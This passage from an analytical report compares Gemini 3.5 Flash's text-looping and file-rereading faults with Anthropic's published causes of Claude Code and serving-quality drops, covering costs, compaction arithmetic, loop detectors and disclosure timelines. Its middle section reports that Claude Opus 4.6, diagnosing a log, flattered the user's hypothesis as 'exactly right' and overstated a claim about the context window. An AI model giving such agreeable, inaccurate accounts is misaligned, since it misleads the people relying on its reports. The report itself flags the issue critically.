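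Commercial models tend to loop less than open ones. Duan and colleagues compiled 700 long calculations and logic puzzles designed to provoke loops. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of them, nearly always by repeating digits, while the worst open model looped on 62%. Gemini didn't loop on two ordinary sets of difficult questions. Neither team tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, so their results can't identify Google's root cause, which could have been an error in what the model had learned or a fault in the serving system.

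### What a loop costs

Google charges $9 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an answer that repeats text until it reaches the 65,536-token limit costs about $0.59. The same answer costs about $0.49 on Gemini 3.6 Flash. An ordinary 1,000-token answer costs less than a cent on either model.

Even rare loops can therefore make up most of a bill. If 4% of a program's requests loop to the limit and the rest generate 1,000 tokens each, the average is about 3,600 tokens per request, and the loops account for nearly three quarters of the output cost. Developers can reduce this cost by setting a lower output limit, but that also cuts off valid long answers.

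For Antigravity subscribers, a loop uses up quota instead. If the harness keeps the repeated text in the history, the model has to process it again on every later call. One full loop would also take up nearly half of the 135,000 tokens at which Google's callable agent compacts its history. A loop could therefore contribute to a different fault, in which the agent loses track of what it has already read.

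### 160 file reads and two file writes

In an agent loop fault, each answer ends properly but the agent keeps choosing the same actions. When a subscriber reported this in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, Google called it a "tool execution loop" and said the agent can try too hard to fix an unexpected error. It advised users to stop the agent at once, then restate the request with a stricter limit, such as a single attempt. Another user objected that vague instructions couldn't be the whole explanation, because the agent had looped even when asked only to report on three bugs and not to fix them.

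*Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?* describes the best-documented case involving Gemini 3.5 Flash, an unfinished assessment of an AI architecture. The table gives counts of the agent's actions between steps 351 and 776 of the session.

| Action | Count |
|---|---|
| Messages from the model | 194 |
| Reading a file | 160 |
| Listing a folder | 25 |
| Running a command | 4 |
| Writing a file | 2 |

By step 420, the agent had read the user's procedure for checking scientific claims, three long documents, a task list and an analysis of gaps, then written and run a program to verify part of the work. But it then read the same material three more times and never wrote the assessment.

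According to the diagnosis posted in the thread, compaction caused the problem. The three documents came to about 100,000 tokens, and their contents disappeared from the history each time the harness compacted it. The agent then opened the documents again, which filled the history and triggered the next compaction.

Some arithmetic shows how an agent could stay trapped this way. Let *C* be the size at which the harness compacts the history, *F* the size of the files the agent needs to compare, and *S* the size of the standing instructions and the summary. The room left for reasoning and writing is

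*C* − *F* − *S*.

In Google's callable agent, *C* is 135,000 tokens. If *F* is 100,000 and *S* is 25,000, the agent has 10,000 tokens left. If it uses those up before it starts to write, it loses the documents and has to start again. Saving a 1,000-token note on each document would break the cycle, because the agent could then compare the notes.

However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this diagnosis, so it needs as much checking as any other agent's report. Anyone with the log can verify the counts, but the explanation is less certain. The user suspected compaction, and Opus replied that the hypothesis was "exactly right". It also claimed that Gemini 3.5 Flash physically couldn't hold enough information, but the model's context window could have held the three documents ten times over. If compaction was to blame, the limit came from the harness. Opus wrote the assessment itself, but it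 had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong the first time.

The repeated passes are much better evidence of a fault than the ratio of 80 reads to each write, which Opus emphasized. The ratio is weak evidence because reviewing documents involves a lot of reading and little writing, and if Antigravity displays long files in parts, even one careful pass could need dozens of reads.

The model may also have contributed. An agent that can't work out how to begin a difficult assessment may return to the files because opening one is always possible and rarely looks like a mistake, whereas the assessment is easy to get wrong. The small model in the artificial task similarly returned to the start.

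### Which layer could fix each fault

A fix could come from several layers, and the same layer may help with one fault but not the other.

| Layer | Text looping | Agent loop fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model to leave repeated text and end its answer | Train it to save notes and recognise finished work |
| Serving system | Choose tokens more randomly or penalise repeated ones | Little effect if each answer is normal |
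| Harness | Stop the answer, discard the repetition and try again | Save notes before compaction and limit repeated actions |

Google released its June fix as a new model version, so it probably changed the weights or the serving settings. Neither change would necessarily have helped the agent in the log.

The user who reported the repetition wondered about the frequency penalty, a serving setting that lowers the score of tokens the model has already used. A strong penalty could stop some loops, but it would also damage code, which has to repeat brackets and variable names.

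The software around the model can also start a text loop. In the thread about Gemini 3, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash wrote "end." over and over until it ran out of tokens. The developer's program required answers in a strict data format, which apparently left the model no valid way to finish. The loops stopped when the developer dropped that requirement for complex tasks. Workalizer's case also involved formatted data, so the two cases may have had a similar cause.

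Detecting a loop before the text repeats is harder. Duan and colleagues found that a model starts repeating its meaning before it repeats its wording, and built a detector that looks for this in the model's internal activity. For most models, it detected loops about 40 or more sentences ahead. On one model it caught 76% of loops but also flagged 28% of normal answers. If one answer in 100 loops, then 1,000 answers would produce about 8 correct alarms and 277 false ones. Checking for text that has already repeated many times wastes some tokens but makes far fewer mistakes.

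Cursor, a rival coding tool, already stops agents that appear to be looping. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user complained that this happened repeatedly with Gemini models. Retrying undid every change since the user's last message, but the tokens still counted toward the limit. In *Agent looping error on cursor 2.3*, another user had seen the error twice within days while using Gemini 3 Flash and put the cost at $1.50. Stopping a loop limits the waste, but the user has to pay for the finished work again unless the tool keeps it.

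For agent loops, Opus proposed that the harness step in when an agent opens the same file three times. That rule would interrupt useful work. On the invoice task, an agent might open the file with the date function before its first edit, after that edit, and again when the shipping labels break. Counting only repeated views of an unchanged file would avoid this, though an agent may still have a good reason to reread a file after compaction. Opus also suggested making the agent save its analysis before each compaction, which addresses the suspected cause more directly. A separate agent could also read each document and return a short summary to keep the main agent's history small. Antigravity 2.0 already allowed this, but the agent in the log didn't use it.

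Repeating text and constantly rereading files can both leave a task unfinished, which looks like poor endurance to a developer who comes back to it. Fixing the repeating text could therefore seem to improve endurance a great deal, even if the model had become no better at programming. If the chance of a text loop fell from 0.5% to 0.05% per call, the share of 100-call tasks without one would rise from 61% to 95%. Agents that kept rereading files would still fail to finish.

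### Complaints after the fix

Users continued to report loops. *Gemini 3.5 Flash (Medium), Antigravity 2.0 consistent errors and doom loops* was posted between about 20 June and the middle of July, judging by thread numbers, so the user who posted it probably had the new version, unless that version had not reached everyone yet.

The agent in that thread only had to restart a server after a successful build. Its displayed reasoning turned to the "cwd" (current working directory), the folder in which a command runs. It confirmed the folder several times in different words, then wrote "Cwd: workspace" four times in a row, and later more than a dozen times. It repeated the same meaning before it repeated the same text, as Duan and colleagues had found. At one point the model wrote that it might be overdoing the repetition, but it soon started again.

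The transcript is strong evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash could still loop, but it is little help in estimating how often. The user had stopped a very similar loop a few minutes earlier. If the harness kept that text in the history, the text would have made another loop more likely, so the two loops may have had a single cause. Because so many people use Antigravity, complaints could also continue even after a very successful fix.

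*Gemini 3.5 Flash (High)* instead describes an agent loop fault, in which the agent read the same files up to three or four times before doing anything with them. The user tried the same setup with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models and reported no loops. If all four models ran in Antigravity under the same conditions, that would suggest compaction alone didn't cause the loops and 3.5 Flash handled it worse than the others. But the user didn't say how many times they ran each model. The complaint also isn't evidence against Google's fix, which was for repeated text. A harness can cause similar behaviour when it loses a model's earlier reasoning, as happened with a bug in Anthropic's Claude Code.

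Google could check whether the June fix worked by comparing how many answers reached the output limit while repeating themselves before and after the release. An outsider would need a long run of answers without loops, because even if one answer in 1,000 looped, a sample of 3,000 would contain no loops about 5% of the time.

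## Quality drops in Claude Code whose causes were published

Google has not explained what caused the faults in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic has twice published the causes of similar complaints about its Claude models, in September 2025 and April 2026. Users suspected both times that the model had got worse, but Anthropic found faults outside the model, in its serving system in 2025 and in Claude Code, its coding agent, in 2026.

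The 2026 case is closer to Google's. Users said Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected Anthropic's kit for building agents and its Cowork product, but not its API.

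### A lower default effort level

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort level to high. For some users, the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In its internal tests, medium scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks and made quotas last longer.

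The tests had therefore detected the drop, and Anthropic had judged it worth accepting. But a small average drop can hide a large one on difficult work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent solves 95% of easy tasks at both levels, but 50% of hard tasks at high and 40% at medium. If 90% of the test tasks are easy, the score falls by only one point, from 90.5% to 89.5%. A developer who uses the agent mainly for hard tasks would get a fifth fewer of them solved.

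Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the switch to medium effort in a dialog box. It then added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days. Google's Low variant was a milder step because users had to choose it.

### Reasoning lost after a break

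Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session's history, so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches the history, but removes it from the cache after a period of inactivity to make room for other sessions. The first message after a long break therefore takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a user returns after an hour to a 900,000-token session and the next message uses up a significant part of the quota.

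On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the cost and delay of resuming a session after an hour's break. Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose the developer with the invoices returns from lunch, and the agent works out that the shipping labels need their own date format. It makes the edit and moves on. The history now contains the edit but not the reason for it, so the agent may treat the unusual format as a mistake and change it back. Users saw this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

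Some users also reported that their quotas ran out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because removing reasoning changed the history, which stopped the cache from working. If a cached token counts as a tenth of a new one, rereading 100,000 tokens counts as 10,000 new tokens with the cache and 100,000 without it. At worst, then, rereading would have used ten times as much quota, the opposite of what Anthropic had intended.

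The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and few tests leave a session idle that long. An experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug hard to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after introducing it.

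Anthropic later tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given the other code needed for context, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

### An instruction to write less

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April. It tends to write more than its predecessor, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more output tokens. To shorten its answers, Anthropic added to Claude Code's standing instructions a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail.

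Anthropic did not explain how this lowered code quality. A likely reason is that the model rereads its own notes on later turns. On the invoice task, it might write: "Three places format dates. The shared function also sets the dates on shipping labels, so changing it would break them unless I give them their own format." That note is 27 words, two over the limit, and a shorter one might leave out the labels.

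Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic restored the earlier instructions on 20 April, four days after changing them.

InfoQ presents the 3% as the overall drop in quality, but it comes from a single test. If a company runs enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, though the same test is less likely to do so for two models. A drop this small is also easy to miss. If the 3% means that success fell from 60% to 57%, then by the formula used earlier for the June update, detecting it takes about 4,230 tasks per version, or about 1,300 if both versions get the same tasks and their results differ on 15% of them.

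InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found requests for brevity, such as "short and concise", in the instructions after Anthropic restored the old version. These phrases are not the length limit, so they may have been in the older instructions too.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the instructions on each model, to release risky changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the public version.

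### What the three causes leave unexplained

Because the changes overlapped, two developers could get different quality on the same day. On 1 April, someone who kept the default effort and returned to an old session encountered both active faults, while someone who had set the effort to high and never took a long break encountered neither. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code extremely sloppy even at maximum effort. The caching bug could explain that, but the lower default can't.

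None of the three faults affected users with the current version from 10 to 16 April, but Nolan's article about the backlash appeared on 14 April. Many complaints were about earlier weeks, and some users may not have updated. Others may have encountered ordinary mistakes or a fault that Anthropic did not find.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit files after reading much less of the surrounding code. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic published.

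The dates fit less well, because Nolan reports that the shift began in late February, before the first change on 4 March, and was already reporting on the analysis two days before the third change. Cherny replied that Anthropic had stopped showing users all of the model's reasoning but had not reduced it. That could explain why Laurenzo found less reasoning in the files, but not why the agent read less code before editing. Another possible cause is a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason.

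The size of the overall drop is also unclear. Anthropic didn't say how much the lower effort level or the caching bug affected coding quality. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. That figure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it can't be compared with the 3% drop on Anthropic's test.

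Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. These results aren't evidence that Claude Code got worse that spring, because they compare two models rather than the same product before and after the changes.

### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August 2025, the first fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a future context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

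About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted and received a worse answer. Some had many more, because a session that had reached the wrong server tended to return to it. Suppose ten developers each send 100 requests, and 160 of the 1,000 are misrouted. If sessions keep returning to the same server, one developer might get 100 poor answers, another 60 and the other eight none, rather than 16 each. The eight would then have good reason to doubt that the other two had seen a real problem.

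The risk also varied by platform. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

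The third fault affected how the serving system selects each token. The system first narrows the choice to the most likely tokens, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. Under certain conditions, a bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, made this method return the wrong tokens. If a token with a probability of 95% was left out, the system had to choose from tokens that together had only 5%.

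Anthropic had unknowingly masked this compiler bug since December 2024, when it noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. It later attributed the problem to rounding, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones. Probabilities of 0.4512 and 0.4508, for example, are identical in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one, so two steps could rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released a fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

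Turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, then switched to an exact method. It did not publish the share of requests affected by either this fault or the corrupted output.

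By late August, one Sonnet 4 user could be getting poor answers all day while another saw an occasional Thai word and a third noticed nothing unusual, so their reports together looked like random variation. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Even if a test had sent 0.8% of its tasks to the wrong servers and all of those tasks had failed, a success rate of 60% would have fallen only to 59.5%. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong.

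Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. Such tests might have caught the misrouting, but they could easily miss the faults of 2026, because a working server can't detect that Claude Code has sent it an incomplete history.

### Complaints about the delay

Anthropic disclosed the 2025 faults in stages. By 30 August it had acknowledged 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) found this notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) gave dates for two bugs and described the first as affecting a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the full account, including the 16% peak, on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

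A developer who paid for Claude complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that customers on the $200 plan had received weeks of degraded output while communication "dropped to zero". The claim about communication is exaggerated, given the August notice about Opus, but Anthropic gave the dates of the misrouting only after correcting it.

The criticism was harsher in 2026. Some users told Anthropic they felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Jethwa wanted companies to tell users about a problem they are investigating, even before they know its cause.

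Anthropic replied to Fortune that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had "documented in full". An Anthropic spokesperson had earlier pointed out that the changelog listed the lower effort level, and Cherny said a pop-up had told users about it. At least for the first change, this is a fair answer to LeadDev's claim that Anthropic degraded Claude Code "silently" for seven weeks. It doesn't answer Jethwa's objection, since Anthropic fixed the caching bug on 10 April but didn't explain it until 23 April.

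Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has denied deliberately making its models worse. All three changes in 2026 were meant to reduce computation, through less reasoning, shorter histories and shorter answers. They were also meant to give users faster responses or longer-lasting quotas, so Anthropic may have had both motives. Its denial is more believable for the models than for Claude Code, where it knowingly chose a default that scored slightly lower.

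On 23 April, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. Like Google's resets, this restored only recently used quota. If Anthropic's limits renew at least weekly, the reset couldn't make up for quota the caching bug had used before 10 April.

### The Anthropic and Google cases compared

| Case | Layer at fault | Time from change to fix | Published explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
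| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving system | 30 days | Cause, dates and share of requests | Corrected routing |
| Claude: corrupted output | Serving system | 8 days | Cause and dates | Change undone |
| Claude: token selection | Serving system | 9 to 17 days | Cause and dates | Change undone, then an exact method |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Effort level | 34 days | Reason and dates | Change undone, quota reset |
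| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Harness | 15 days | Cause and dates | Bug fixed, quota reset |
| Claude Code: length limit | Harness | 4 days | Cause, dates and one test result | Change undone, quota reset |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash: tokens used on simple tasks | Effort level, by Google's remedy | 6 days after launch | Token use not properly measured | Low variant, quota reset |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash: June update | Not disclosed | Two weeks after launch | One sentence on the result | New model version, quota reset |
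| Gemini 3.5 Flash: repeating text | Not disclosed | Start unknown | Fault named, cause said to be known | New model version, quota reset |

Google may have responded faster than Anthropic, but the start dates of its faults are unknown, except for the token use, which dates from the launch. Even for Anthropic, the time to detect a problem differs from the time to fix it. Anthropic began investigating in late August 2025, about three weeks after the misrouting started. In 2026 it began investigating in early March, within days of the first change, but took another month to undo that change.

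Anthropic undid a change in four of its six cases. If complaints stop after a company undoes one change, that is some evidence that the change caused them. Google instead released new model versions, each of which could have altered several things at once.

Similar symptoms do not show that Google's faults had the same causes as Anthropic's. The Gemini agent that kept rereading three documents had probably lost them to compaction, whereas the bug that made Claude Code seem forgetful after a long break removed only its reasoning. Gemini's repeated text could have come from the weights or the serving system, but Anthropic's serving faults produced stray characters and broken code, not endless repetition. Even within Claude Code, worse code could result from less reasoning, lost reasoning or notes that were too short.

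Developers can also use published causes to decide which work to check again. Someone who used Claude Code that spring could start with sessions between 26 March and 10 April that had been idle for more than an hour. A developer who used Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity before the June update had no such dates or conditions, so they would have had to recheck everything the agent had done since 19 May.
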